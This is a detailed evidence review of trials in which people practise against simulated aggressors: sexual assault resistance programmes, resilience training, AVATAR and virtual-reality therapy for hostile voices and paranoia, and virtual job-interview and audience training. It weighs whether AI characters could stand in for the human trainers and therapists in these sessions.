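Modern evidence on assertiveness training is limited, and Speed and colleagues describe it as a forgotten treatment. It should offer the most direct evidence, since people practise saying no to someone who pushes back. The British analysis of social anxiety grouped social-skills training with exposure, so it can't show the effect of social-skills role-play alone. The evidence from stress inoculation is weak. One study pooled by Saunders and colleagues compared three sessions of training with equal time on something else in 20 men who were anxious around women. The effect on their anxiety was about 0.9, but a sample of 20 could easily produce such a result by chance.

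Programmes against sexual assault provide a much harder test because researchers can ask whether participants were later assaulted. Early programmes did poorly. According to Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2015), in *Efficacy of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program for University Women*, one of them reduced completed rape over nine weeks, but only among women with no history of victimisation. Three of four later studies found no significant reduction, and in the fourth the benefit disappeared after two months.

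Senn and colleagues tested a longer programme, the Enhanced Assess, Acknowledge, Act programme (EAAA), with 893 first-year women at three Canadian universities. They randomly assigned each woman to the programme or to a short session that offered brochures about sexual assault. EAAA lasts 12 hours and has four units. Women learn to recognise danger from men they know, practise resisting verbal pressure, and learn forceful verbal and physical defence, including two hours of self-defence against larger attackers. The final unit covers what the women want from sex and relationships. Compared with earlier programmes, EAAA includes more practice, puts less weight on "assertive communication", and teaches women to escalate their resistance if a man persists.

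Over the following year, 7.7% of the women in the programme experienced a completed or attempted rape, against 15.5% of the control group. That is one fewer woman experiencing either for every 13 who took the programme. In *Secondary and 2-Year Outcomes of a Sexual Assault Resistance Program*, Senn, Eliasziw and colleagues (2017) followed the women for up to two years. The table gives the percentage of each group who had experienced each outcome by then.

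| Outcome | Control, 1 year | EAAA, 1 year | Control, 2 years | EAAA, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 9.8 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 8.1 |
| Attempted rape | 9.3 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| Completed coercion | 14.1 | 10.7 | 17.8 | 13.1 |
| Attempted coercion | 23.5 | 15.0 | 27.4 | 17.6 |
| Non-consensual contact | 42.0 | 27.0 | 47.9 | 33.4 |

The reduction in attempted rape lasted for the full two years, but the reduction in completed rape shrank from 46% to 31% and was no longer statistically significant. Only women who had joined in the first year of recruitment received the final survey, so the two-year figures are less certain. Senn and colleagues suggest that students may need a refresher in their second year.

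Completed coercion is the outcome most relevant to practising with a chatbot, because it includes giving in after continual verbal pressure or a threat to end the relationship. It was also the only outcome on which the programme had no significant effect at any point. Attempted coercion did fall, so the programme may have helped women stop some men early. Senn and colleagues point out that coercion happens more often in longer relationships, whereas EAAA concentrated on acquaintances and new partners. Even so, the programme sharply reduced attempted rape but did less against persistent pressure, perhaps from people the women cared about. Skills that a user rehearses against an invented bully may not transfer to her mother or boyfriend.

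Participants in the trial knew which group they were in and reported their own experiences, which might have biased the results in either direction. Women who had taken the programme might have concealed an assault because they felt they should have stopped it, or might have recognised and reported more assaults because of what they had learned. Nobody knows the size of these biases. Later evidence is encouraging. *An Internet-Delivered Sexual Assault Resistance Intervention for Undergraduate Women (The IDEA3 Trial)* (Peitzmeier, Senn and colleagues) cites a study at five other universities that again found fewer completed rapes. *I Felt Powerful and Confident* (Crann, Senn and colleagues, 2021) analysed responses from 445 women who had taken EAAA. Within two years, 42% had used at least one of its strategies, and most of the women said that their efforts had stopped an attack.

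The benefit was less certain for survivors of an earlier rape, who made up nearly a quarter of the participants. Among them, the one-year risk of completed rape was 17.1% with the programme and 22.8% without it, a relative reduction of 25% that could easily be due to chance. Among the other women, the risk was 1.8% with the programme and 5.8% without it. The trial was too small to establish whether the programme works less well for survivors. Survivors were less likely than the other women to attend at least three of the four sessions (83.5% against 92.8%).

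The EAAA trial is the strongest evidence that rehearsal with people can change what happens with a real aggressor. Role-play was one of many components, and the trial can't show how much it contributed. The women also practised noticing danger early, resisting and getting away, so the result doesn't support training people to endure hostility. An AI exercise that rewards the user for staying calm through ten minutes of abuse could teach them to tolerate it instead of resisting or leaving.

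### Preventive resilience training

Hospitals that want to prepare staff for stress usually offer gentler training than simulated abuse. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, covered 44 randomised trials in *Psychological interventions to foster resilience in healthcare professionals* (2020) and another 30 in *Psychological interventions to foster resilience in healthcare students* (2020). Many of the programmes taught mindfulness, CBT techniques or both. Most trials compared training with a waiting list or another undemanding control, and most ran the training in groups with an instructor in the room.

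Immediately after training, healthcare professionals scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on resilience and 0.61 lower on stress than control groups. Students scored 0.43 higher on resilience and 0.28 lower on stress. Training reduced depression among professionals but had almost no effect on their anxiety. Among students, it reduced anxiety but did not clearly reduce depression. The two groups may need different things, but each estimate rests on only five to fourteen trials, so the difference may well be noise.

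Cochrane rated the certainty of all these results as very low, which means further research is very likely to change them. Many trials were small, and most had a high or unclear risk of bias. Very few followed professionals for long, and none reported long-term results for students. Only three trials of professionals and three of students reported on adverse effects. None found any, but this is weak reassurance because some preventive programmes elsewhere have left participants worse off.

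Newer reviews are slightly more positive. *Psychological Intervention to Promote Resilience in Nurses* (Han and Yeun, 2023) found an effect of 0.59 on nurses' resilience immediately after training, but only 5 of its 15 trials were randomised. *Workplace Mental Health Programs for Healthcare Workers* (2026) rated the evidence for resilience and self-compassion programmes as low to moderate in certainty. In that review, 34 of 41 effectiveness studies reported at least one significant benefit. The review warns that studies with good results are more likely to be published, and a study that measures many outcomes has many chances to find a significant benefit.

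A higher questionnaire score does not by itself show resilience, because a nurse can agree that she bounces back quickly even if nothing stressful happened to her that month. Cochrane asks future researchers to record which stressors each participant meets. A trial could then compare trained and untrained nurses after similar abuse from patients' relatives. This is the comparison most needed to evaluate practice with a hostile AI.

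### What the trainers contributed

None of these trials isolates the value of a human trainer, and the indirect evidence conflicts. *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for affective disorders, anxiety disorders and somatic conditions* (2024) summarised seven meta-analyses that concentrated on anxiety disorders or PTSD. Internet treatment beat passive controls by 0.55 to 1.15 standard deviations and did not differ significantly from equivalent treatment in person. But most of the meta-analyses of anxiety and PTSD symptoms were of low or critically low quality, and internet treatment often includes a therapist who answers messages. In sexual assault prevention, by contrast, Peitzmeier and colleagues report that courses women click through alone have not reliably changed even knowledge and attitudes. Those courses were also shorter than EAAA, so the lack of a facilitator may not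 fully explain their results. The results also may not apply to a chatbot, which can answer questions as slides cannot.

Peitzmeier and colleagues' online version of EAAA still has two facilitators lead each group by live video, and every woman takes part with a partner who is physically with her. Before the course, a facilitator interviews each applicant for half an hour, checks that she has a safe place to take part, and asks about physical limitations. The interview lets the facilitator adapt the course before anything goes wrong, and it does not exclude survivors. Peitzmeier and colleagues plan to enrol 1,920 women and finish collecting data in May 2027. Their trial will show whether the programme still works online, but it will not test a version without facilitators.

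The trials gave trainers very different amounts of control over pacing. In *Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy*, a trial with 916 US veterans, therapists could vary the length of treatment between 10 and 14 sessions. EAAA facilitators followed a detailed manual, and in a sample of recordings they covered 94% of the required content. This is somewhat encouraging for software, which can follow a script at least as faithfully. But the facilitators had up to ten days of training and could answer a question or change the tone of a discussion without departing from the manual.

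Feedback is probably the easiest part to automate. Low and colleagues conclude that people often adapt to pressure without explicit lessons in mental skills, but still advise coaches to support trainees and encourage them to learn from mistakes. In pressure training, however, the task usually provides clear feedback, such as whether the ball went in, whereas a nurse who has just answered an insult depends on someone's judgement of whether her reply was good.

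Repair, what a trainer does when practice leaves someone worse off, is the part of a trainer's work that is hardest to replace and least studied. EAAA includes some of it in advance. Its facilitators assume that every group includes survivors, and teach that only the perpetrator is responsible for an assault. Participants' belief that women provoke rape fell by 0.73 standard deviations after the course, and the difference was still 0.51 two years later. This matters because resistance training can imply that a woman who fails to resist is at fault. The simulated mother softens at every good reply, which similarly implies that the person practising is at fault if she does not soften.

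## Trials of hostile avatars voiced by therapists

AVATAR therapy is the closest that clinical trials have come to practice against a hostile AI. It treats people with psychosis who hear abusive voices by having them answer back to a computer-generated avatar of the voice. A therapist speaks all of the avatar's words. Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018), in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*, credit Julian Leff with inventing the therapy in 2008. They estimate that a quarter of people with psychotic conditions continue to hear voices despite treatment.

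### How a therapist plays the persecutor

In the first session, the patient spends about 20 minutes creating a face and a voice for the persecutor. The software offers a set of faces to reshape and recolour, including a few non-human ones such as a devil, a witch and a robot. Sliders change the pitch and roughness of the therapist's speech until it resembles the voice the patient hears. *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) describes a match of about 70% as good enough, because trying for a perfect one can overburden the patient.

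During the dialogue, the therapist watches the patient by webcam from another room and alternates between speaking as the avatar, repeating the voice's insults word for word, and speaking as themselves, encouraging the patient to stand up to it. The avatar starts out hostile and gradually gives way. *Participants' experiences of AVATAR therapy for distressing voices* reports that the confrontation takes place in the first three sessions. In later sessions, according to *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices*, the avatar concedes and the patient and therapist turn to other problems, such as what the patient believes about the voice.

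Patients face the hostile avatar only briefly. Sessions in Garety and colleagues' trial lasted about 65 minutes, but the dialogue with the avatar took only 10. The rest was spent preparing for the dialogue, sometimes with a role-play, and discussing it afterwards. A patient who completed the brief course therefore spent about an hour in total with the avatar, which was no longer hostile for part of that time.

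The therapist controls the intensity from moment to moment. In Challenge, the Danish version, patients meet the avatar in a virtual-reality headset while the therapist sits in the same room. According to *The CHALLENGE trial* (Smith, Mariegaard and colleagues, 2022), therapist and patient list things the voice says, the therapist chooses from that list, and the two of them can move the avatar nearer or further away. The patient can remove the avatar with a panic button or take off the headset. *Immersive Virtual Reality–Assisted Therapy for Distressing Voices in Psychosis* (Christensen, 2025) reports that anxiety led therapists to change the pace or length of the encounters for 29% of patients.

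### AVATAR2

In the AVATAR2 trial, Garety and colleagues randomly assigned 345 people to a brief course of six sessions, an extended course of twelve, or usual care alone. The participants had been in contact with mental health services for 13 years on average, and nearly all took antipsychotics. The brief course focused on assertiveness, self-esteem and facing the avatar. Patients in the extended course began the same way and then explored how the voice related to their lives, including any past abuse or bullying. The table gives each course's benefit over usual care as an effect size (d), with "ns" marking results that were not statistically significant.

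| Outcome | Brief, 16 weeks | Extended, 16 weeks | Brief, 28 weeks | Extended, 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress caused by voices | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.22 (ns) | 0.38 (ns) |
| Frequency of voices | 0.24 (ns) | 0.30 | 0.32 (ns) | 0.43 |
| Overall severity | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.36 (ns) | 0.42 (ns) |

Both courses reduced distress by the end of treatment, but the absolute reductions were small. Patients started at nearly 16 on a 20-point scale, and the extended course lowered their scores by 1.6 points more than usual care did. Three months later, the estimated benefit was smaller and much less certain, with a plausible range for the extended course from slight harm (−0.21) to a large benefit (0.98).

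AVATAR2 can't separate the effect of confronting an abuser from the effect of regular meetings with an attentive therapist, because its control group received only usual care. The first large trial, by Craig and colleagues, compared the therapy with supportive counselling and still found an effect size of 0.8 on severity at the end of treatment. But a small, experienced team delivered the therapy in that trial, whereas 17 of the 19 therapists in AVATAR2 were new to the method.

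An independent committee judged that the treatment had caused none of the serious adverse events. It rated six as "possibly related", one in the brief group and five in the extended group, mainly because they happened close in time to the therapy. Such ratings are hard to make for people who often need hospital care anyway, so comparing the randomised groups is more informative.

| Serious adverse events | Usual care (115 people) | Brief (116) | Extended (114) |
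|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric admissions | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Referrals to a crisis team | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Other psychological events | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Physical illness | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Violent incidents involving police | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All events | 14 | 14 | 30 |

The brief course looks as safe as usual care. The extended group had about twice as many events as either other group, spread over 28 people, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. One of the two deaths was a suicide by a person with a long history of admissions for suicidality. The cause of the other is unknown. Independent reviewers linked neither death to the therapy.

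Garety and colleagues suggest that therapists who saw patients for longer had more opportunity to notice and report problems. This may explain part of the gap, but trial staff also searched the medical records of all three groups, where a crisis referral should appear whether or not a therapist reported it. Physical illness does not explain the gap, since the extended group still had 22 psychological events against 11 in the brief group. Both courses included the abusive dialogues, but only the extended one also explored past trauma. The insults may therefore have been less dangerous than the memories they led to, although the trial was too small to compare the two courses reliably. Patients were also less likely to finish the extended course (58%) than the brief one (82%).

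### Voices in daily life

Most studies of practice cannot check whether a gain carries over to a real aggressor. *The Impact of AVATAR Therapy on Voice Hearing in Everyday Life* (Edwards, Smith and colleagues, 2025) could, because the aggressor was a voice the patients heard in their daily lives. A phone app prompted 200 of the AVATAR2 participants ten times a day for six days, before treatment and at both follow-ups, to report whether the voice was present, how upsetting it was and whether they were standing up to it.

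When the voice was present, people who had taken the extended course found it less upsetting than the usual-care group did, by 0.7 points on a seven-point scale at 16 weeks and 0.9 at 28 weeks. The brief course did not change how upsetting people found the voice. Neither course changed how often the voice was present at the phone prompts, although the extended course had reduced its frequency as measured by interviews about the past week. Participants answered only about 40% of the prompts, and only about half of the participants supplied any data at each follow-up, so these results are less reliable than those of the main trial.

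Neither group stood up to the voice any more than before. This is disappointing for rehearsal because the avatar had the persecutor's face, voice and phrases, which made the conditions for transfer nearly ideal. Edwards and colleagues interpret the result differently, noting that therapists now put less emphasis on answering back, which can keep a person's attention on the voice, and more on helping the person do what they want to do. In the main trial, both courses did improve scores on a questionnaire about accepting the voice and acting independently of it.

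After both courses, patients considered the voice less powerful than the usual-care group did when it was on their mind but not speaking. While it was speaking, the difference was not significant. Similarly, a nurse could feel confident about dealing with angry relatives until one starts shouting.

### The Challenge trial

*Immersive virtual reality-assisted therapy targeting persistent auditory verbal hallucinations* (Smith, Vernal and colleagues, 2025) tested the Danish version in 271 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder. Half were assigned to seven weekly sessions and two later boosters. The others received extra support from their usual clinics, intended to match the therapy in frequency and length. This comparison makes the trial a harder test of the therapy than AVATAR2.

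At 12 weeks the therapy had reduced the severity of voices, with an effect size of 0.27, but had no significant effect on distress, on how powerful the voice seemed or on assertive responses to it. The difference in severity was no longer significant at 24 weeks, though voices were slightly less frequent at both 12 and 24 weeks. The Mental Elf's *The Challenge of VR for voices in psychosis*, a critical review of the trial, points out that severity fell by 2.3 points, less than the 3 to 5 points Smith and colleagues had suggested patients would need to benefit noticeably.

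Six serious adverse events may have been related to the therapy. Five patients entered hospital because their voices had got worse, and one harmed themselves. According to The Mental Elf, symptoms temporarily worsened in 37% of patients. During the 12 weeks of treatment, 30% of the therapy group spent time on a psychiatric ward, compared with 22% of the control group. With about 135 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the therapy put roughly one patient in twelve in hospital. Women reported more adverse events than men, including more admissions.

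In AVATAR2, by contrast, psychiatric admissions were almost equal across the groups. The headset may explain the difference between the trials, since it makes the encounter more intense, but chance or differences between the patients could also explain it. According to The Mental Elf, it is also unclear how thoroughly the Danish team monitored adverse events.

### What patients found helpful or unbearable

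Christensen interviewed ten patients from the Danish Challenge trial and eight therapists. *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud* (Rutter-Eley, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people from the British AVATAR2 trial. Most of the interviewers had heard voices themselves. Both sets of interviews probably give too favourable a picture, because all ten Challenge patients had completed at least six of the seven sessions and only three of the 19 AVATAR2 participants had dropped out.

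Many patients found it easier to stand up to a face than to a disembodied voice. They also valued having someone else hear the voice. Several said earlier clinicians had treated it as a symptom and never asked what it said, whereas this therapist had heard it and even spoken its lines. Some patients learned to question their voices. One Danish patient's voice used to threaten that the patient's family would die unless the patient cut themselves or took an overdose. When the patient began asking whether it was sure, the voice admitted that it was not.

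The first meeting with the avatar was usually the worst. One patient shook and collapsed in the chair, torn between running away and fighting. Charlotte, a British patient (all names here are pseudonyms), called her first session one of the hardest days of her life, though she finished the course and felt more in control. Most patients' fear eased within a few sessions, but Grace's did not, and she stopped after five dialogues because she was going home and crying every night.

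The avatars could be too realistic or not realistic enough. Two British patients dropped out before any dialogue because the face on the screen meant nothing to them or seemed crude. A Danish patient was glad that the likeness was imperfect at first, because an exact copy would have made it hard to tell the therapist from the voice. Several patients found it reassuring to know that the scene was unreal, while others had to make an effort to pretend it was real. One patient, Charlotte, knew who was speaking and minded hearing the insults from a therapist she liked.

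The voice a patient hears can retaliate, a risk that seems peculiar to this treatment. Most of the Danish patients said their voices objected to the therapy, and one patient's voice became so threatening that the patient went into hospital, though they later returned and finished. A nurse's practice won't make tomorrow's relatives angrier, but someone who rehearses against a simulated violent partner and then tries the lines at home could face a similar danger.

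Learning to stand up to the avatar did not always help patients with the voice they actually heard. Three British patients who learned to do so noticed no improvement outside the sessions. One of them, Mai Su, forgot what she had practised and screamed back when the voice got loud. She also felt that the way the avatar backed down was unrealistic.

In *Patient perspectives on modified virtual reality-assisted therapy for persistent auditory verbal hallucinations*, Rasmussen, Vernal and colleagues (2026) asked 15 patients about changes meant to make practice more like real life, including avatars with emotional expressions and settings patients would recognise. The patients generally thought these helped, though opinions varied. Rasmussen and colleagues recommend introducing familiar settings gradually. This fits the research on renewal, but nobody has yet tested whether the changes improve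 results.

### Face Your Fears: simulated strangers for people with paranoia

Face Your Fears, another Danish trial, used simulated people to treat paranoia. Patients wore a headset and entered a virtual bus, café, shopping street, park or supermarket, where they could test their suspicions about the people around them or act out the worst case. The therapist sat in the same room and adjusted the crowd size, eye contact and background noise as the patient's anxiety rose or fell. Patients could stop by taking off the headset or asking for a break.

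The feared attack never comes in most of these scenes, so they resemble ordinary exposure more than AVATAR therapy does. In *Virtual reality-based versus standard cognitive behavioral therapy for paranoia*, Jeppesen, Vernal and colleagues (2025) compared ten sessions each of virtual reality-based CBT and standard CBT, which could include exposure in real places. They analysed data from 254 people.

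The two treatments were almost equally effective, with a difference in effect size of 0.04. Paranoia fell by more than a quarter in both groups, but there was no untreated group, so how much of this was due to therapy is unknown. The virtual-reality group spent more time in exposure and rated its quality higher, but did not have better results. The standard group's real-world homework may have made up for having less exposure in the sessions.

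The safety results were mixed. In the six months after treatment, 21.6% of the virtual-reality group and 15.6% of the standard group went into hospital. Over the whole study, there were two suicide attempts in the virtual-reality group and eight in the standard group, none of which the investigators linked to the trial. These numbers are too small for either difference to be good evidence that one treatment is safer. Virtual reality may still be useful where real exposure is hard to arrange or patients are too frightened to attempt it.

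### Could software replace the therapist?

These trials show that many people with a severe mental illness can face simulated abuse, tailored to hurt them, and improve somewhat in the short term. That counts against the view that realistic hostility is too dangerous to use. If it can help people whom hospitals have treated for years, most healthy adults could presumably tolerate a milder version, since they also start with a much lower risk of ending up in hospital. But the trials provide little evidence on whether healthy adults would benefit, because a nurse, for example, meets a different relative each week rather than one persecutor with a familiar set of insults.

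The case for unsupervised use is much weaker, because in every trial a clinician was there to change or stop the session. Therapists in AVATAR2 had nearly 12 years' experience on average and usually discussed their cases with a supervisor every week. Therapists also considered the patient's state before starting the dialogue. One of the Danish therapists said that on some days using the headset would have been unethical, so they spent the session on another problem. A program could include questions about how users feel before the insults begin, but it would have to rely on their answers.

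Patients said human company made the fear bearable. One doubted they could have managed the anxiety without the therapist and a support worker in the room. Trust in the therapist also helped people return after a bad first session. Even the three British patients who dropped out described a good relationship with their therapist. An app that plays only the abuser doesn't offer this relationship. In both voice-hearing trials, patients also remained under the care of a mental health team.

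Therapists could misjudge whether to stop treatment. One patient felt for three weeks as though her father, whose voice she heard, was holding her in a vice. Her therapist and the supervisor thought they should stop, but she insisted on continuing, and the voice disappeared. A rule that automatically ended treatment whenever symptoms got worse would have stopped hers before that happened, though it might have prevented another patient's hospital admission.

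Even with a therapist present, 48% of Challenge patients had at least one session in which therapists reported a technical fault. In one session, a patient's headset played her own words back to her in a loop, and the therapist took 10 to 15 seconds to realise what was wrong. For a short time after the session, she heard both the loop and her hallucinated voice. If she had been alone, she might have mistaken the loop for another hallucination.

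No trial here compared the same hostile dialogues with and without a therapist, so these trials don't prove that a therapist is indispensable. The Mental Elf cites a trial in which automated virtual-reality therapy helped people with psychosis who were afraid to go out, so some of them can benefit from software-led exposure, but that program was not designed to abuse them. Garety and colleagues say that work is about to begin on AI characters that could conduct the avatar dialogues and let patients practise between sessions. A careful test would first have a therapist watch the AI's dialogues and interrupt if needed, and would compare hospital admissions as well as symptoms before anyone removed the therapist.

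## Trials of simulated coercion, job interviews and audiences

In AVATAR therapy, therapists imitated an abuser whom each patient already knew. Other researchers have simulated strangers in situations that many people face: a date who won't accept a refusal, a job interview, a speech to an audience. They used live actors, therapists, scripted programs or films for these roles, and none used a language model. Some of the researchers later counted how many participants were assaulted or found jobs, which few studies of practice do.

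### Refusing a coercive man

Psychologists at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas built a virtual-reality simulation in which young women practice refusing a man's sexual pressure. The first version was for college women. According to SMU, each woman wore a headset and sat in a bucket seat, and the simulation placed her in a car on a stormy night beside a man who had offered her a lift. A live actor spoke the man's lines and controlled his face and movements. Over 10 to 12 minutes, the man went from small talk and flirting to sexual pressure and anger.

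My Voice, My Choice adapted the idea for schoolgirls. *Teen girls report less sexual victimization after VR assertiveness training* (Allen, 2015) is the university's account of a trial with 78 girls aged about 14 to 18 at one city high school. The psychologist Lorelei Simpson Rowe and colleagues randomly assigned 42 girls to the training and 36 to a waiting list.

The training took 90 minutes, and a female facilitator led it for two to four girls at a time. She spent the first half hour explaining and demonstrating firm refusals, such as stating a limit in a steady voice. Each girl then put on a headset and sat on a couch in a virtual bedroom beside a male character, again controlled by an actor. In the mildest scene he kept asking for her phone number. In later ones he pressed her to kiss him, and he grew more aggressive and persistent as she resisted. Each girl played three scenes of two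 to three minutes, less than ten minutes in all. The girls knew that they could stop at any time and that nobody would touch them. After each scene, the facilitator and the other girls suggested improvements, such as refusing without an apology.

The training therefore taught skills before applying pressure, as stress inoculation does, and raised the pressure in steps. In SMU's *Virtual Reality-Based Assertiveness Training Reportedly Leads to Less Sexual Victimization*, Simpson Rowe says that many of the girls had thought of themselves as assertive but found being assertive harder than they expected, and that many also seemed more confident once they had refused successfully and the others had praised them.

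Every month for the next three months, the girls answered a standard questionnaire about violence from boys they were dating. In that time, 10% of the trained girls and 22% of the girls on the waiting list reported sexual victimisation. The training did not reduce physical violence.

Among girls who had already experienced more dating violence, those who took the training later reported less distress and less psychological victimisation, which includes boys yelling at them, calling them names or trying to frighten them. Simpson Rowe considers this noteworthy because earlier programmes had mostly worked less well for such girls or not at all. It also contrasts with EAAA, the programme for university women, whose benefit was uncertain for survivors of rape. But the finding concerns insults and threats, not sexual victimisation, and it depends on only some of the girls in an already small sample.

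The main result is fragile too. The percentages correspond to about four girls out of 42 and eight out of 36, and on those counts alone, chance would produce a gap this large in more than one trial in ten. The girls on the waiting list got no attention from a facilitator. All the girls reported their own experiences, so the doubts about self-report in the EAAA trial also apply here.

The trial also cannot show that the virtual man made the difference. Simpson Rowe acknowledges that encouraging girls to stand up for themselves may have been enough. In SMU's earlier pilot with college women, which apparently did not use the headset, the control group's rate of sexual victimisation over three months was also twice that of the women who had practised. EAAA, which used ordinary role-play, reduced assaults. The virtual man may add little to practice with people, but replacing the actor with software,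 which Simpson Rowe calls an important next step, could make practice easier to provide.

A later trial tested a web version of the programme. In a master's thesis, *Evaluation of Web-Based My Voice, My Choice for Decreasing Sexual Violence Victimization*, Johnson (2019) randomly assigned 141 college women to the web version or to another activity. *Evaluation of a Web-Based Assertive Resistance Program for Decreasing Sexual Violence Victimization* (Johnson and Simpson Rowe, 2019) reports that 76 women took the programme and 65 did the other activity. The trained women reported less unwanted sexual contact over the following month, and Johnson estimates that one fewer woman experienced it for every seven who took the programme.

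This was a better test because it had more participants and gave the control group something to do. But the estimate is suspiciously large, since EAAA's 12 hours of in-person training achieved about the same absolute reduction in non-consensual contact over a whole year. The web version presumably had no actor responding to each woman, so even a solid result would be weak evidence about simulated opponents. Few other trials can settle the matter. *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality*, a scoping review, found only eleven studies that had tested virtual reality to prevent or respond to sexual violence, and some of those trained bystanders or measured their behaviour.

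### Molly Porter, the virtual interviewer

Job seekers can practise with Molly Porter, a virtual hiring manager in Virtual Reality Job Interview Training. Despite its name, the program runs on an ordinary computer. The user answers aloud, and speech-recognition software interprets the answers. Molly's manner goes from friendly to professional to inappropriate as the interviews get harder, and her mood changes with the user's replies. The program scores each interview from 0 to 100 and gives feedback on a transcript. It offers about 40 interviews, or more than 20 hours of practice, before the content feels repetitive.

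*An RCT of Virtual Reality Job Interview Training* tested the program in 90 people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, major depression or similar conditions. All were clients of a supported employment service in Chicago, which helps people with mental illness find ordinary paid jobs quickly. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to use the service and practise with Molly, and 36 to use the service alone. The table shows how many found a job within nine months.

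| Participants | Service and Molly | Service alone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23 of 54 (43%) | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| People whom the service had not helped within 90 days | 13 of 25 (52%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Recent clients | 10 of 29 (34%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |

The difference across all participants was not statistically significant. The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit, because the pandemic cut recruitment short of the planned 160 people. When the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as substance use and social understanding, the odds of finding a job were about three times as high with Molly, which was significant (p = 0.027). But they tested only for a benefit, using a one-sided test. This halves the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong. A two-sided test would give about 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of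 0.05.

The second row is weaker evidence, although it looks much more impressive. The researchers planned to recruit only people new to the service. When too few joined, they also admitted existing clients, and later divided the sample into the two groups. People in the second group had either used the service for at least 90 days without finding a job, or found one and lost it within 90 days.

Researchers can divide any sample by age, sex, diagnosis or other traits, and a treatment will look good in some of the groups by luck. If they test a useless treatment in ten independent subgroups, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Naming a subgroup before seeing the results prevents researchers from picking the luckiest one.

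This subgroup's result is more believable than most. The subgroup's definition came from earlier research, and people who have struggled to find work plausibly have more to gain from interview practice. But if one more person in the subgroup's control group had found a job, the difference would have just missed significance. The researchers note that they had not predicted the result and that it needs replication. Anyone who accepts it should also accept the result in the third row, where practice did nothing for recent clients, the people for whom the researchers had designed the trial.

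Practice had a clearer effect in less hostile situations, such as job interviews. Compared with the control group, people who practised with Molly, a simulated interviewer, improved by 0.33 standard deviations in interview skill, as rated by assessors who did not know who had practised, and by 0.42 in confidence. Their anxiety about interviews fell by 0.31. But they did no better in role-plays of a conversation with a new neighbour or a landlord, even though these also required them to speak up to a stranger. Likewise, a nurse who learned to calm a simulated mother might be no better at standing up to a bullying surgeon.

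A member of staff, usually a researcher, met participants for each session, helped them log in if necessary and went through the feedback with them. Those who took part completed about nine interviews on average, or three hours with Molly. In the control group, 47% did at least one mock interview with an employment specialist. The researchers had asked specialists not to give mock interviews to the Molly group, but 17% of that group had one anyway. The trial therefore partly compared practice with software to practice with people, which would tend to make Molly's benefit look smaller.

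People who practised with both Molly and a specialist had the highest employment rate, 56%, but there were only nine of them. They were not randomly assigned to do both, so they may have been the most determined job seekers.

A newer trial strengthens the case for the program as a whole. *A pragmatic randomized controlled trial of virtual reality job interview training* (2025) studied 101 people in two US prisons who were learning a trade before release. Across the full sample, those who also practised with the program had 3.76 times the odds of finding work within six months of leaving prison, and they found it sooner. The trial doesn't confirm that the program helps people whom a service has already failed, because these prisoners had not yet looked for work outside. *Exploring Vocational Training Interventions for Adults With Autism Spectrum Disorders* describes trials in autistic young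 people that reported better interview skills, some of which also measured confidence and anxiety.

### Virtual audiences and strangers for social anxiety

Virtual-reality exposure lets people with social anxiety practise speaking to an audience or talking to strangers without leaving the clinic. *Virtual Reality Therapy in Social Anxiety Disorder* (Emmelkamp, Meyerbröker and Morina, 2020) cites a meta-analysis that found an effect size of 0.82 in its favour against waiting lists and other passive controls. It did slightly worse than other active treatments (−0.24), but the difference was not significant.

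Trials comparing virtual exposure directly with exposure to real people have had conflicting results. Anderson and colleagues found no difference between virtual and group exposure, each lasting eight weeks. Bouchard and colleagues combined each kind of exposure with the rest of CBT. Emmelkamp and colleagues interpreted that trial as showing that patients did better with virtual exposure, but *Virtual reality in treatment of psychological disorders*, a later review, describes the results of the two kinds of exposure as statistically comparable.

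*The Use of Virtual Reality Interventions to Promote Positive Mental Health* describes a trial in which Kampmann and colleagues tested exposure without any cognitive therapy. Twenty patients had virtual exposure, 20 had exposure in person and 20 waited. Each treatment lasted ten sessions of 90 minutes. In the virtual sessions, patients returned clothes to a shop, went on a blind date and answered a journalist's questions, among other things. Both treatments reduced social anxiety more than waiting did, but three months later the patients who had practised in person were less anxious than those who had practised virtually.

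The therapist's role may explain some of this disagreement. In Bouchard's trial, the therapist sat with the patient and discussed the experience as it happened, while in Kampmann's the therapist was in another room, choosing what the virtual people would say. If that is the reason, virtual exposure works best with a human companion. But the trials also differed in their patients and in how much other therapy they included, and the groups were small enough that chance could also explain the disagreement.

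A virtual setting does not seem to make treatment easier to stick with. Emmelkamp and colleagues report that patients dropped out about as often as they did from in-person exposure. The proportion who got worse was similar to that in other therapies and lower than among people on waiting lists, although this analysis covered all anxiety disorders together. In a small pilot of a home version, software crashes and flat batteries kept four of the five patients who started from completing the treatment.

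*Virtual reality exposure therapy for reducing social anxiety in stuttering* (Chard, Van Zalk and Picinali, 2023) reports a pilot trial in 25 people who stutter. They received cardboard headsets by post and used their own phones as the screen. Thirteen had three weekly sessions with a virtual therapist, while twelve waited. The main test compared the two groups' change in social anxiety from before treatment to after it, and showed no clear benefit. Social anxiety did fall in the treated group over the following month, but the waiting group had started treatment by then, so there was no untreated group to show whether it would have fallen anyway. With 25 people, the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect.

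Like the nurse's fear, the fear felt by people who stutter is partly accurate, since some listeners do react badly to their speech. Chard and colleagues suggest that exposure for people who stutter could include occasional bad reactions, as inhibitory learning theory recommends. They also criticise an earlier virtual-reality study for letting users retreat to a calming scene when they felt too anxious, which may have reinforced avoidance.

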